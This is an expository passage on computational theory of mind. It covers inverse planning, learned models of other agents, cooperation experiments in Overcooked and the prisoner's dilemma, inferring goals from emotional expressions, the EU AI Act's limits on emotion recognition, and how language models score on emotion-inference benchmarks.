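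Some philosophers deny that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Ana's intention to crack the eggs would then consist of her desire for an omelette and her belief that cracking eggs will help her get one.

Most of the programs described below are closer to Sinhababu's picture, because they represent goals and beliefs but no commitment to a particular plan. This omission can affect their predictions. Suppose two recipes suit Ana equally well and she has chosen one. On Bratman's account, she will probably stick with it. A program that recalculates her best option at every step predicts the two recipes with equal probability until something she has done, such as chopping an onion, makes one quicker.

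### Inverse planning step by step

Inverse planning infers a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. It needs a list of candidate goals with a starting probability for each, and a planner that gives the probability of every move someone might make if they had that goal. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, use a planner of this form:

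P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′, g))

Here C(a, g) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for reaching goal g that begins with move a, and the sum runs over all available moves a′. The planner is "noisily rational", meaning that it usually follows low-cost plans but sometimes makes a poor move. As in the prisoner's dilemma model, a larger β means fewer poor moves.

Suppose Ana walks into the kitchen she shares with Ben. The fridge is to the left and the sink to the right, and the robot assigns equal probability to her wanting to cook and her wanting to wash up. If she wants to cook, a step to the left leaves her two steps closer to the fridge than a step to the right would. With β at about 0.42, the formula gives a probability of 0.7 for a step to the left and 0.3 for a step to the right. If she wants to wash up, the probabilities are reversed.

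Ana takes three steps to the left. After each step, the robot multiplies the weight of each goal by the probability that Ana would take that step if she had that goal. It then divides each result by the total to get the probability of each goal.

| Steps to the left | Weight of "cook" | Weight of "wash up" | Probability of "cook" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
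| 2 | 0.245 | 0.045 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.1715 | 0.0135 | 0.93 |

No single step was strong evidence, but together the three steps make the robot fairly sure of Ana's goal. Multiplying their probabilities assumes that each step is a separate choice, given the goal and Ana's position. If she is really walking round a puddle on her way to the sink, one cause explains all three steps, and the robot has in effect counted the same evidence three times.

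### Inferring goals and beliefs together

People act on what they believe, so an observer who is wrong about someone's beliefs will often be wrong about their goals too. Ana's son moved the leftovers from the fridge to the freezer while she was out. She comes back and walks to the fridge. The robot assigns equal probabilities to her wanting the leftovers and her wanting the milk, which is in the fridge, and an 80 per cent probability to her still believing the leftovers are in the fridge. The calculation below uses invented figures for how likely she is to walk to the fridge in each case.

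| Ana wants | She believes the leftovers are in | Prior | P(walks to fridge) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leftovers | the fridge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| leftovers | the freezer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| milk | the fridge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| milk | the freezer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.82, and the two rows for leftovers make up 0.37 of that, so the probability that Ana wants the leftovers is about 45 per cent. A robot that assumed she knew about the freezer would put it at only 10 per cent. It would conclude that she had come for milk and wouldn't tell her where the food was.

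Ying and colleagues tested whether people infer goals and beliefs jointly. They showed 100 American adults animations of a player trying to reach one of four gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, each door needed a key of the same colour, and some of the keys were in closed boxes. Only the player knew what was in each box. Each participant saw 9 of 18 mazes. At several points they marked the gems the player might be trying to reach and rated, from 1 to 7, statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1".

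In one maze the player picks up a red key. Only the circular gem requires a red key, so that gem is probably the target. The player also needs a blue key to reach it but walks past box 1, which would be strange if the player believed the box held one. When the player passes box 2 as well, the blue key is probably in box 3. Both the participants and the researchers' program reached these conclusions. The program starts with every combination of target gem and box contents and reweights them after each move, as the robot did with cooking and washing up.

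The program's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. The correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04 for a simpler program, which assumed that the player always moves closer to the gem. The player often has to walk away from the gem to fetch a key, and only an observer who thinks in terms of means and ends can make sense of that.

These figures are impressive, but the study made belief easier to infer than it usually is. Because the player knew everything, the statement "the player believes there is a blue key in box 3" was true exactly when box 3 held a blue key, so people could have answered by working out where the keys were, without thinking separately about beliefs. No maze resembled the leftovers example, in which Ana's walk is evidence of a false belief. The correlation of 0.92 also depended on the program initially treating each statement as equally likely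 to be true or false. It fell to 0.86 when the program instead treated every arrangement of keys as equally likely.

### Partners who don't fit the model

The robot's 93 per cent depended on its assumption about how reliably Ana acts on her goals. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.42, the same three steps would have made it only about 65 per cent sure that she wanted to cook. With β at 2, a single step would have made it 98 per cent sure. If Ana is half asleep and wandering about, the robot with β at 2 will be confidently wrong. An observer can reduce this risk by treating the partner's reliability as another unknown, as Albarracin's agents did in the prisoner's dilemma.

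This helps only with random mistakes. Suppose Ana has rearranged the cupboards and keeps looking for cups in their old place, where the plates now are. A model that allows only for random slips will soon infer with near certainty that she wants a plate. Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, object more broadly that models built on rational belief and rational action omit biases, emotions and personality, which affect both what people want and how they pursue it. For example, an introvert may take a longer route to avoid a stranger. A designer can add such influences to the planner, but must then estimate their strength for each person.

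The robot makes a different error when the true goal is missing from its list. Suppose Ana has come to feed the cat, and each of her three moves would have a probability of 0.05 if she wanted to cook and 0.02 if she wanted to wash up. The ratio is 2.5 to 1 per move, or about 16 to 1 after three, so the robot becomes 94 per cent sure that she wants to cook. It is as confident as before, although her moves were unlikely under both goals.

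The robot can allow for goals it has not listed by reserving some probability for "something else". Suppose it gives this option a prior of 10 per cent, splits the rest equally between the two goals, and assumes that someone doing something else makes each of five possible moves with a probability of 0.2. After Ana's three strange moves, the probability of "something else" rises to 93 per cent. This does not reveal that she is feeding the cat, but it gives the robot a reason to watch for longer or ask. When she really is heading for the fridge, as in the first example, the extra option makes little difference, and the probability of cooking still reaches 92 per cent.

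### Learning to read agents from examples

In inverse planning, a designer writes the planner, but a neural network can instead learn from examples how agents behave. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a system that does this without a built-in assumption that agents have goals or make plans. One part of ToMnet uses an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes to summarise its character as a set of numbers. A second part uses the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode to summarise its state of mind. A third part uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

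In the simplest experiment on what such a network learns, Rabinowitz and colleagues created populations of simulated agents that moved around a grid at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for going up, down, left or right or staying put. Almost every agent in one population strongly favoured one move, while most agents in another spread their moves more evenly. They then trained a separate network for each population, using 1,000 of its agents.

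Suppose a new agent goes left once. An ideal observer using Bayes' rule would put the probability of it going left again at about 96 per cent if the observer knew that the agent came from the first population, but at only 25 per cent if it came from the second. The second figure is barely above the 20 per cent for a blind guess among five moves. The networks' predictions were close to the ideal ones, which shows that they had learned how much a single observation reveals about the kind of agent they were trained on.

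A network's predictions got worse when it was tested on agents from a population it had not trained on. This problem is similar to a badly chosen β, but harder to notice because the network learns the assumption from its training data and no one writes it down. Training on a mixture of populations helped. In later experiments, ToMnet also learned to infer the goals of agents that plan and to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs in a version of the Sally-Anne test.

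Inverse planning and ToMnet have complementary strengths. An inverse planner can handle a kitchen it has never seen, because it can work out the most efficient route to the fridge in any layout, but it has to solve a planning problem for every candidate goal. ToMnet does most of its computation during training, so it answers quickly. It can also learn habits a designer wouldn't have thought to include, as long as the agents it trained on had them.

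A model that learns to infer intentions also needs training data, but nobody can observe an intention directly. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained networks to predict a partner's intentions in Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and score by serving soup. For training, they took the partner's intention at each moment to be the next thing the partner did with an object, such as picking up an onion or putting it in a pot. They point out that this assumes players never change their minds halfway and never press the wrong button.

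This definition gives the wrong intention for both the glass and the jar. If a player picks up a plate by accident, the plate is labelled as the intended goal. If a player heads for an onion on the counter, finds that the partner has taken it and fetches a plate instead, the plate is labelled as the goal from the start. This probably matters little for skilled simulated players, but a network trained in the same way on beginners would learn to treat their mistakes as plans.

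### Experiments on shared goals

When agents share a goal, reading each other's intentions mainly helps them avoid doing the same job twice. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) measured this benefit in a cooking game modelled on Overcooked. Players had to pick, chop and cook three ingredients and serve the soup. A soup earned 150 points if served at once, minus one point for every time step of delay. Any player could do any job, and the players could not communicate.

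Lim and colleagues compared two computer players. Both could plan well, but only one inferred what its partner was doing. It used Bayes' rule to estimate, from its partner's last move, which job the partner had in mind. If both were after the same job and the partner was closer, it left that job to the partner and chose another. In the experiment, 27 people played with one computer player, 28 with the other, and another 28 pairs of people played with each other, all on the same five kitchen maps. Lim and colleagues also ran games between the computer players. The table shows how many more points a team scored when the computer player could infer intentions.

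| Partner | Gain from inferring intentions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 121.8 | 69.7 to 173.9 |
| A program that infers intentions | 60.9 | 50.2 to 71.6 |
| A program that doesn't | 26.8 | 16.5 to 37.1 |

Two programs that could not infer intentions scored an average of about 490 points per map, and giving one of them the ability raised the score by roughly 5 per cent. The gain was relatively larger on maps where the jobs were far apart, which makes sense because a wasted trip takes more time there. Giving the second program the ability too added another 60.9 points, compared with 26.8 for the first, so the skill seems to be worth more when the partner also has it.

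Pairs of people still scored highest. Some found a trick that the programs could not have learned, in which one player chopped the onion and the other picked it up from the far side of the chopping board, saving a long walk. The programs also used intentions in a very simple way. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to a rule of thumb: if my partner is closer, leave it to them. The experiment shows that knowing what a partner is about to do helps, but a very shallow model of the partner was enough to get the benefit.

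Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built an agent using active inference, a framework in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring about what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The agent kept its own beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what the other agent believed. At each step, it predicted what the other would probably do, then chose its own move in response.

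In one task, two agents in opposite corners of a nine-cell grid had to swap places. The shortest path for each went through the centre, but if they met there, both got permanently stuck. Two ordinary agents met in the centre and got stuck. When one agent could anticipate the other, it went round the edge and both arrived, although neither had been told to avoid collisions.

In the other task, both agents knew of one apple and were equally far from it. If they arrived together, chance decided which of them ate it. The agent that modelled its partner looked elsewhere and found a second apple. This did not require generosity. Competing for the known apple would get the agent half an apple on average, so if an unexplored cell had an even chance of holding an apple, exploring would be no worse for the agent and would raise the pair's expected total from one apple to one and a half.

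These demonstrations use a tiny grid, and only one of the two agents models the other. They show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would. If each agent expected the other to take the centre, both might go round the edge and could even meet there.

Ni and colleagues worked on a harder version of the problem, in which an agent has to cooperate immediately with an unfamiliar partner. This is difficult because agents that train together develop private conventions. In the paper's example game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and has to convey it to Bob with one of four actions. Each pair that trains together settles on one of 24 possible codes, so a new Bob who knows a different code will guess wrong. The usual remedy is to train one agent with many partners, but that agent often learns a compromise that works moderately well with all of them instead of adapting to each one.

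Their method trains several specialists instead. They created ten Overcooked partners with different random incentives and grouped them by how well they played with each other's teammates. For each group, they trained one specialist player and one network that predicts what partners in that group will do next. They also trained a general network to predict partners of every kind. When the system is paired with a new partner, it compares the general network's predictions with those of each group's network and plays as the specialist for the group whose predictions are closest.

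With ten new partners, the method did at least as well as a single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was restricted. When Ni and colleagues increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in the hardest kitchen, both methods improved, but theirs improved more.

Some of their results suggest that inferring intentions was not essential. In one variant, the networks predicted the partner's next button press, such as a step up or down, instead of a purposeful action like fetching an onion, and scores dropped only a little. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from recognising what type of player the partner was, which any reliable sign could reveal. All the partners were programs with fixed strategies, whereas a person who noticed that the system had changed its approach might change theirs as well.

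### Acting so as to be understood

Ana is also inferring what the robot is trying to do, and the robot can make this easier by choosing actions that reveal its intention. Ordinary behaviour is often enough. Lim and colleagues describe a kitchen in which Bob is standing nearest to the vegetables, so the other cooks expect him to prepare them. His first steps towards the vegetables confirm this, and the other cooks turn to different jobs.

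Sometimes, though, the most efficient action is ambiguous. Suppose the robot is reaching for a mug that stands next to a plate. It will reach straight ahead with a probability of 0.5 if it wants the mug and 0.4 if it wants the plate. An observer who initially thought both equally likely would then be only 56 per cent sure that it wanted the mug. A reach that swings wide on the mug's side is less efficient and so less likely, with a probability of 0.1 if the robot wants the mug and 0.01 if it wants the plate, but it would make the same observer 91 per cent sure. A robot that wants Ana to move out of the way in time may therefore do better to take the longer path.

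To choose such actions, an agent needs a model of how it looks to others. In *Expressing Motivations By Facilitating Other’s Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacq, Johal and colleagues built one by having each agent interpret its own past behaviour with the same rule it used to interpret others. The rule assumes that an agent repeats an action if it liked what happened last time and switches if it didn't.

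They illustrate the idea with an agent that can press a button whenever a light comes on. Half the time, pressing gives it a glass of wine, worth 1, and half the time an electric shock, worth −0.9. Pressing is slightly better on average than doing nothing, so an agent that only maximises its reward will press every time. An onlooker who follows the rule will conclude that it enjoys electric shocks. If the agent instead skips one press after each shock, the onlooker can work out that it wants the wine and dislikes the shocks. The agent loses only 0.05 on average per skipped press.

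Jacq and colleagues then had two agents play 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with neither knowing the other's payoffs. Ordinary learning agents soon defected all the time, and each inferred from this that the other found mutual defection rewarding. On average, they estimated its value to the other at about 0.9, when it was really 0. When the researchers rewarded the agents mainly for each other's apparent satisfaction, they settled into defection even faster, because each wrongly inferred that it satisfied the other.

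In another version, the agents spent 400 rounds in the middle of the game acting to reveal their preferences. Agents that valued the other's satisfaction learned more about each other's payoffs and then began to cooperate all the time. The revealing phase was not enough by itself, since agents with a different extra reward also went through it but still misread each other and went back to defecting.

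This worked between agents that used the same rule to interpret each other. People explain behaviour in other ways. If the robot skips a turn to show that it disliked a result, Ana may well think it has broken down.

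## Emotional expressions as evidence of what someone wants

Someone who dislikes a result can frown, which is quicker than skipping a turn. To use an emotional signal as evidence of what a person wants, an observer has to know what she is reacting to, as with Ana's frown at the blue plate.

In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) use the example of Amy, a school student who hopes to attend the local state college while her parents want her to attend a private one. A friend who sees Amy's face can recognise that she is disappointed. A friend who knows her hopes and hears that the state college has rejected her can predict the disappointment without seeing her. A friend who knows how both colleges answered, but not which one she preferred, can infer from her disappointment which one she wanted.

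*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) surveys 298 studies in affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. About a third of the studies were on detecting emotions from faces, voices, text or bodily signals, and a quarter were on how emotions arise and influence thought. A program that only labels faces can be very accurate and still be unable to work out how Amy would have felt if the state college had accepted her. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) describes such programs as capable of perception but not of cognition about emotion. A cooperative robot usually needs the label only as a step towards working out what someone wants, such as where Ana wants the plate.

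### How events lead to emotions

To infer what someone wants from their emotions, an observer needs some idea of how emotions arise. According to appraisal theories, people evaluate an event against their goals, and this appraisal produces the emotion. The same event can therefore produce different emotions in different people. A cancelled flight upsets someone on the way to a wedding and relieves someone who was dreading the trip.

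An appraisal has several dimensions, including whether the outcome is what the person wanted and how much control she thinks she had over it. Gandhi and colleagues used appraisal theory to assign an emotion to each combination of these two.

| | She thought she had control | She thought she had little control |
|---|---|---|
| **The outcome she wanted** | joyful | grateful |
| **An outcome she did not want** | frustrated | disappointed |

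People's everyday understanding of emotions doesn't always match such tables. Gandhi and colleagues also wrote stories that varied in whether the outcome seemed safe and whether the person expected it. For these stories, the theory's label matched people's choices only 41 per cent of the time, whereas participants agreed with the majority of the others 69 per cent of the time. A machine that has to predict how Ana's colleagues will interpret her reaction should therefore learn from people's judgments as well as from the theory.

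Some appraisal theorists think that the face shows the appraisals themselves. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an account in which particular appraisals directly produce particular elements of an expression, and observers first infer the appraisals, then infer the emotion from them.

### Reverse appraisal

Reverse appraisal means working backwards from someone's emotional reaction to the goals that would explain it. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022) explains it with the prisoner's dilemma. A partner who smiles after both players have cooperated seems to value cooperation and will probably cooperate again. A partner who smiles after exploiting you seems to care only about their own score. The smile may be the same in both cases, so you have to know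 what the partner is happy about to infer what they want.

In 2014, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues reported five experiments on how people interpret a partner's emotional expressions, in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*. In one, people responded more negatively to a smile from a competitive partner than to a smile from a cooperative one. According to Ong and colleagues, how people treated the partner in this research depended on the appraisals they had inferred from the partner's expressions.

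Emotions can also reveal beliefs. After Ana walked to the fridge, the robot estimated a 44 per cent probability that she wanted the leftovers and did not know they were now in the freezer. She opens the door and looks disappointed. Suppose the chance of this is 0.7 if she wanted the leftovers and expected to find them there, 0.1 if she wanted them but knew they were in the freezer, and 0.05 if she came for the milk. The robot's estimate then rises to 91 per cent. Her walk was equally consistent with wanting the leftovers or the milk, but her disappointment is much more likely if she expected to find the leftovers. The robot can now tell her where they are.

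Wu, Baker, Tenenbaum and Schulz built a general model of this kind, in which beliefs and desires produce both actions and emotions. The observer inverts the model with Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. Ong, Zaki and Goodman studied how people judge the feelings of someone who has just won or lost a gamble. They sometimes showed participants the gambler's face or words as well as the result, and a Bayesian model that combined the two kinds of evidence tracked participants' judgments. Ong and colleagues point out that these simple models usually represent an emotion as one or more numbers. They can record that John's anger is 6 out of 7, but they can less easily represent whom he is angry with.

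### A partner who defects and regrets it

In a social dilemma, the same move can come from different motives, and an emotional reaction can help to tell them apart. Suppose you are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner who is equally likely to be selfish or prosocial, meaning that they value your payoff as well as their own. You cooperate and the partner defects. If selfish partners defect four times as often as prosocial ones, the probability that your partner is prosocial falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The partner's facial expression can then give you further evidence of which type they are. The numbers in this example are invented.

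| Partner's face after defecting | Probability if prosocial | Probability if selfish | Probability that the partner is prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| You do not see it | – | – | 0.20 |
| Regret | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Joy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

After the defection, the odds that the partner is prosocial are 1 to 4. Regret is eight times as likely from a prosocial partner as from a selfish one, so seeing regret raises the odds to 2 to 1. Joy is 4.5 times as likely from a selfish partner, so seeing joy instead lowers the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 18.

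This matters for what you do next. If prosocial partners cooperate 80 per cent of the time and selfish ones 20 per cent, the chance that your partner will cooperate in the next round is 60 per cent after regret and 23 per cent after joy. Without seeing the face, you would put it at 32 per cent. In a single round defecting would still pay more, but when there are more rounds to come, the face can help you decide whether to give the partner another chance. (The calculation assumes that the regret is genuine. If selfish partners often fake it, it is weaker evidence.)

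### A model with degrees of selfishness

Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, developed this reasoning into a model that allows for more than two kinds of partner. Each partner has a social value orientation, which is how much weight they give to others' payoffs relative to their own. The model represents it as an angle θ, and the value that a partner places on an outcome is

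U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

At 0° the partner cares only about their own payoff, and at 45° they give both payoffs equal weight. At 90° they would care only about the other player's payoff, and at negative angles they would want the other player to do badly.

The model turns these values into probabilities by giving each of the four outcomes o of a round a share V:

V(o) = exp(κ × U(o)) / Σ exp(κ × U(o′))

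The sum runs over all four outcomes, and κ sets how strongly differences in value affect the shares. The probability that the partner cooperates is the sum of the shares of the two outcomes in which they cooperate.

The partner's emotions depend on how its outcome compares with the best possible one. Its satisfaction is its share divided by the largest possible share, and its dissatisfaction is one minus its satisfaction. After mutual cooperation, or after exploiting the other player, the partner shows joy with a probability equal to its satisfaction and regret with a probability equal to its dissatisfaction. If the other player exploits the partner, dissatisfaction is the probability of anger instead of regret, because the other player is to blame.

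The table below applies these formulas to the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before, with κ set to 1.

| | Selfish partner (0°) | Prosocial partner (45°) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of mutual cooperation | 3 | 4.24 |
| Value of exploiting the other player | 5 | 3.54 |
| Value when the other player exploits them | 0 | 3.54 |
| Value of mutual defection | 1 | 1.41 |
| Probability of cooperating | 0.12 | 0.73 |
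| Probability of joy after mutual cooperation | 0.14 | 1 |
| Probability of regret after exploiting | 0 | 0.51 |

After each round, an observer updates the probability of every angle using both the move and the expression:

P(θ | move, expression) ∝ P(move | θ)^α × P(expression | θ, outcome)^β × P(θ)^γ

The last term is the observer's belief before the round, which starts as the partner's reputation. The exponents set how much each source counts. An observer with β at zero would ignore facial expressions, but Terada and colleagues set all three exponents to 1.

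As with inverse planning, the observer can apply what they learn to new situations. For example, someone who has worked out that a colleague cares about other people's payoffs can also guess how she will behave when splitting a bill.

### How well the model fits people's judgments

Terada and colleagues tested the model on data that de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021) had collected from 711 people for *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*. Each person played 20 rounds with a scripted partner. The 18 conditions combined three initial reputations (bad, unknown or good), two strategies (extortionate or generous) and three patterns of expression. A partner with cooperative expressions showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, while one with competitive expressions did the reverse. A neutral partner showed no emotion.

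In one game, the partner had a bad reputation but played generously and showed cooperative expressions. The model's estimate started at 0° and moved towards the prosocial end after two rounds of mutual cooperation with joy. In the third round, the participant exploited the partner, whose angry reaction moved the estimate part of the way back towards 0°. In the fourth round, the partner defected and showed regret, which raised the estimate again. By the last round it was 41°, and the model estimated a 69 per cent chance of cooperation.

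Across all participants, the model's final angle correlated at 0.36 with how people rated the partner's reputation. Its predicted chance of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with how likely people thought the partner was to cooperate in the final round. These moderate correlations account for about 13 and 18 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Both the model and the participants predicted more cooperation from generous partners than from extortionate ones.

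This support for the model is limited because the scripted expressions matched the ones the model assumes, so the data could not show whether real partners express themselves that way. Terada and colleagues also did not compare the model with a simpler one, such as one that uses only a count of the partner's cooperative moves, so it is unclear how much the emotional part contributes. They suggest that the fit was only moderate partly because people differ. For example, some may care more about actions than expressions, or ignore reputation.

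The formulas may also be part of the problem. With the payoffs in the table, exploiting the other player is the best outcome for a partner at any angle from 0° to about 34°, so the model assigns zero probability to such a partner showing regret afterwards. A single regretful look therefore rules out this whole range of angles for good, even if the partner defects in every later round, whereas few people would be convinced so easily.

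An earlier experiment suggests that people do stop acting on such expressions. De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, found that a generous partner's expressions raised or lowered participants' cooperation, depending on the intention they conveyed, but an extortionate partner's expressions had no effect on participants' behaviour. In the model, by contrast, cooperative expressions made even an extortionate partner look more prosocial.

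The expressions still affected how people felt. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues reanalysed the same experiment, in which participants played online with a program they thought was another person. The extortionate version never cooperated right after the participant defected, and only sometimes cooperated after the participant cooperated. The generous version always cooperated after the participant cooperated. After each round, participants reported how they felt about the result. The partner's pattern of expressions influenced these feelings much more than its moves did, but its moves strongly affected what participants decided to do, so people who enjoyed cooperating with an extortionate partner that showed regret did not necessarily keep cooperating.

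### Seeing each other's faces during the game

In all these games, a program chose the partner's expressions. Oudah and Wooders (2026), in *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, instead let players see simplified versions of each other's real expressions. They recruited 172 students in Abu Dhabi, who played the prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs for at least 30 rounds. For half the students, software read each player's face through a webcam and showed the strongest emotion to the other player as a cartoon face. The cartoon hid the player's sex, ethnicity and looks, and it stayed neutral unless the software rated an emotion above 60 out of 100. The other half saw no face.

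Students who could see their partner's cartoon face cooperated more than those who could not. The two groups were about equally likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, but students who could see a face were more likely to cooperate after either player had defected. They also rated their partners as more forgiving. Oudah and Wooders think a sad look after a defection may suggest that the defector feels bad about it, so the other player is more willing to give them another chance.

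The experiment does not establish this explanation. The cartoon could show sadness but had no expression for regret. Every student who could see the partner was also visible to the partner, so some may have cooperated because they felt watched. Oudah and Wooders also ran the two conditions about five months apart, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The statistical evidence is also uncertain. Seeing a face multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.6, but when Oudah and Wooders controlled for both players' previous moves and all the measured emotions, the effect fell to about 1.15 and was no longer statistically significant. By comparison, a partner's cooperation in the previous round multiplied the odds by about 15.

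That adjustment may hide part of a real effect. If a friendly face helped a pair return to cooperation in round 10, the analysis would credit much of the benefit in round 11 to their moves in round 10. However, the analysis lists only 86 players, although 172 took part. It may have treated one student from each condition as the same person, which would make the effect look more certain than it is.

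### Whether a face shows what someone feels

The example of the regretful partner depends on being able to tell regret from joy. Oudah and Wooders used cartoon faces, and in a separate test with 113 people, 99 per cent recognised joy but only 57 per cent recognised contempt. Real faces are less clear. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements do not reliably indicate particular emotions across contexts and cultures. Ogren, writing for the Society for Affective Science, cites the review in arguing that nobody can simply decode an emotion from a face, because prior experience and context shape what we infer.

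Two other papers support this conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces.

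Both reliability and specificity affect the likelihood ratio. An expression is reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they seldom make it otherwise. Suppose your partner has just defected and you mistake joy for regret, or regret for joy, 30 per cent of the time. The probability that you think you see regret is then 0.62 if the partner is prosocial (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 0.34 if they are selfish (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3). The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to about 1.8, so apparent regret raises the probability that the partner is prosocial from 0.20 to only 0.31, instead of 0.67.

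Defenders of reverse appraisal can accept most of these findings, because their theory never assumed that an expression always signals the same emotion. They expect the same smile to mean different things after different outcomes. The study of actors also found that people interpreted the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. On this view, people draw inferences from the face and its context together, so a test that shows only a face leaves out much of the information they normally use.

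Appealing to context is a good reply to the claim that expressions are useless, but context can't make an uninformative expression informative. Suppose Ana purses her lips just as often when she is concentrating as when she is annoyed. If the robot has just put the plate back, she is probably annoyed, but her pursed lips don't make that any more likely. If the robot interprets her face as annoyed because of the plate, and then treats her face as further evidence about the plate, it counts the same evidence twice. To avoid this, it needs to know how Ana in particular looks in each situation. It could learn that over a few months in her kitchen, but a camera in an office full of strangers could not.

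The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. It also cites scientific doubts about such inferences, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion the same way.

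The Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, and it distinguishes detecting a smile from inferring that the person is happy. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Ana is allowed to have a robot at home that learns from her frowns, but the same robot in a restaurant kitchen would probably break the law if it inferred from the cooks' frowns that they were annoyed. It could still detect that a cook keeps taking the same plate out of the dishwasher.

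### How well language models infer emotions

The Commission interprets the ban as not covering software that infers emotions only from what people write, and most tests of language models use written stories. In *What's Next in Affective Modeling?* (2023), Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella tested GPT-4 on reverse appraisal by asking it to predict a person's goal, belief or emotion from the other two.

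Gandhi and colleagues ran a larger test in 2024, with 1,280 questions based on twenty background stories like Amy's. They asked 567 people and three language models to infer the emotion, the outcome or one of the appraisals from the remaining information. The table shows how often an average person and a model gave the same answer as the majority of people. Guessing would match the majority 25 per cent of the time for emotions and 50 per cent for the rest.

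| What they had to infer | Average person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 64% | 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Whether the outcome was what the person wanted | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) |
| Whether the person felt in control | 73% | 87% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Whether the person saw the outcome as safe | 70% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Adding a picture of the person's face raised agreement with the majority view on questions about emotions by about 9 percentage points. But when Claude had to infer the outcome in one set of stories, its agreement with the majority fell from 87 to 73 per cent once it could also see the face.

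Amy and the other characters are fictional, so the majority's answer was the only standard available. A model that agrees with the majority more often than the average person does has learned to predict what people generally think someone would feel, which is useful but different from identifying what a particular person felt.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses real events instead. Its 1,000 accounts of emotional experiences come from British and American participants, who also explained how they had seen the situation, rated it on 22 appraisal questions and named their emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers read the story and tried to give the same answers as the participant. The two strongest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the appraisal ratings slightly better than the strangers did.

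The models were also better than the strangers at identifying negative emotions. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards naming the right emotions and penalises naming wrong ones, Claude scored 0.64, GPT-5.2 0.63 and the strangers 0.56. For positive emotions, the strangers scored 0.62, GPT-5.2 0.56 and Claude 0.49, and the models often missed hope and gratitude. But when Sun and colleagues pooled the answers from all the stories before calculating F1, Claude scored slightly higher than the strangers on positive emotions too.

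Asking models to write out their reasoning helped in one test and hurt in another. In Gandhi's test, telling the models to think step by step raised their agreement with people by about 7 percentage points. In *CAREBench*, the models got worse at identifying negative emotions when they first wrote out how the person had probably seen the situation and then worked from that text. GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.10 and Claude's by about 0.06. One possible reason for the drop is that the models tended to exaggerate the emotions in these texts, as Sun and colleagues noticed. The results may also differ because Gandhi's stories stated most of the relevant appraisals outright, while in *CAREBench* the models had to guess them and reason from their guesses.

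A model can also name the right emotion without being able to explain it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface to Depth*, gave models video clips of people speaking and scored both the emotion they named and the appraisals they gave as reasons. The video model VideoChat-Flash named the right emotion 55 per cent of the time but scored only 3 out of 100 for its reasons. GPT-5.2 scored 56 for its reasons but named the right emotion only 46 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because it had no access to the audio.

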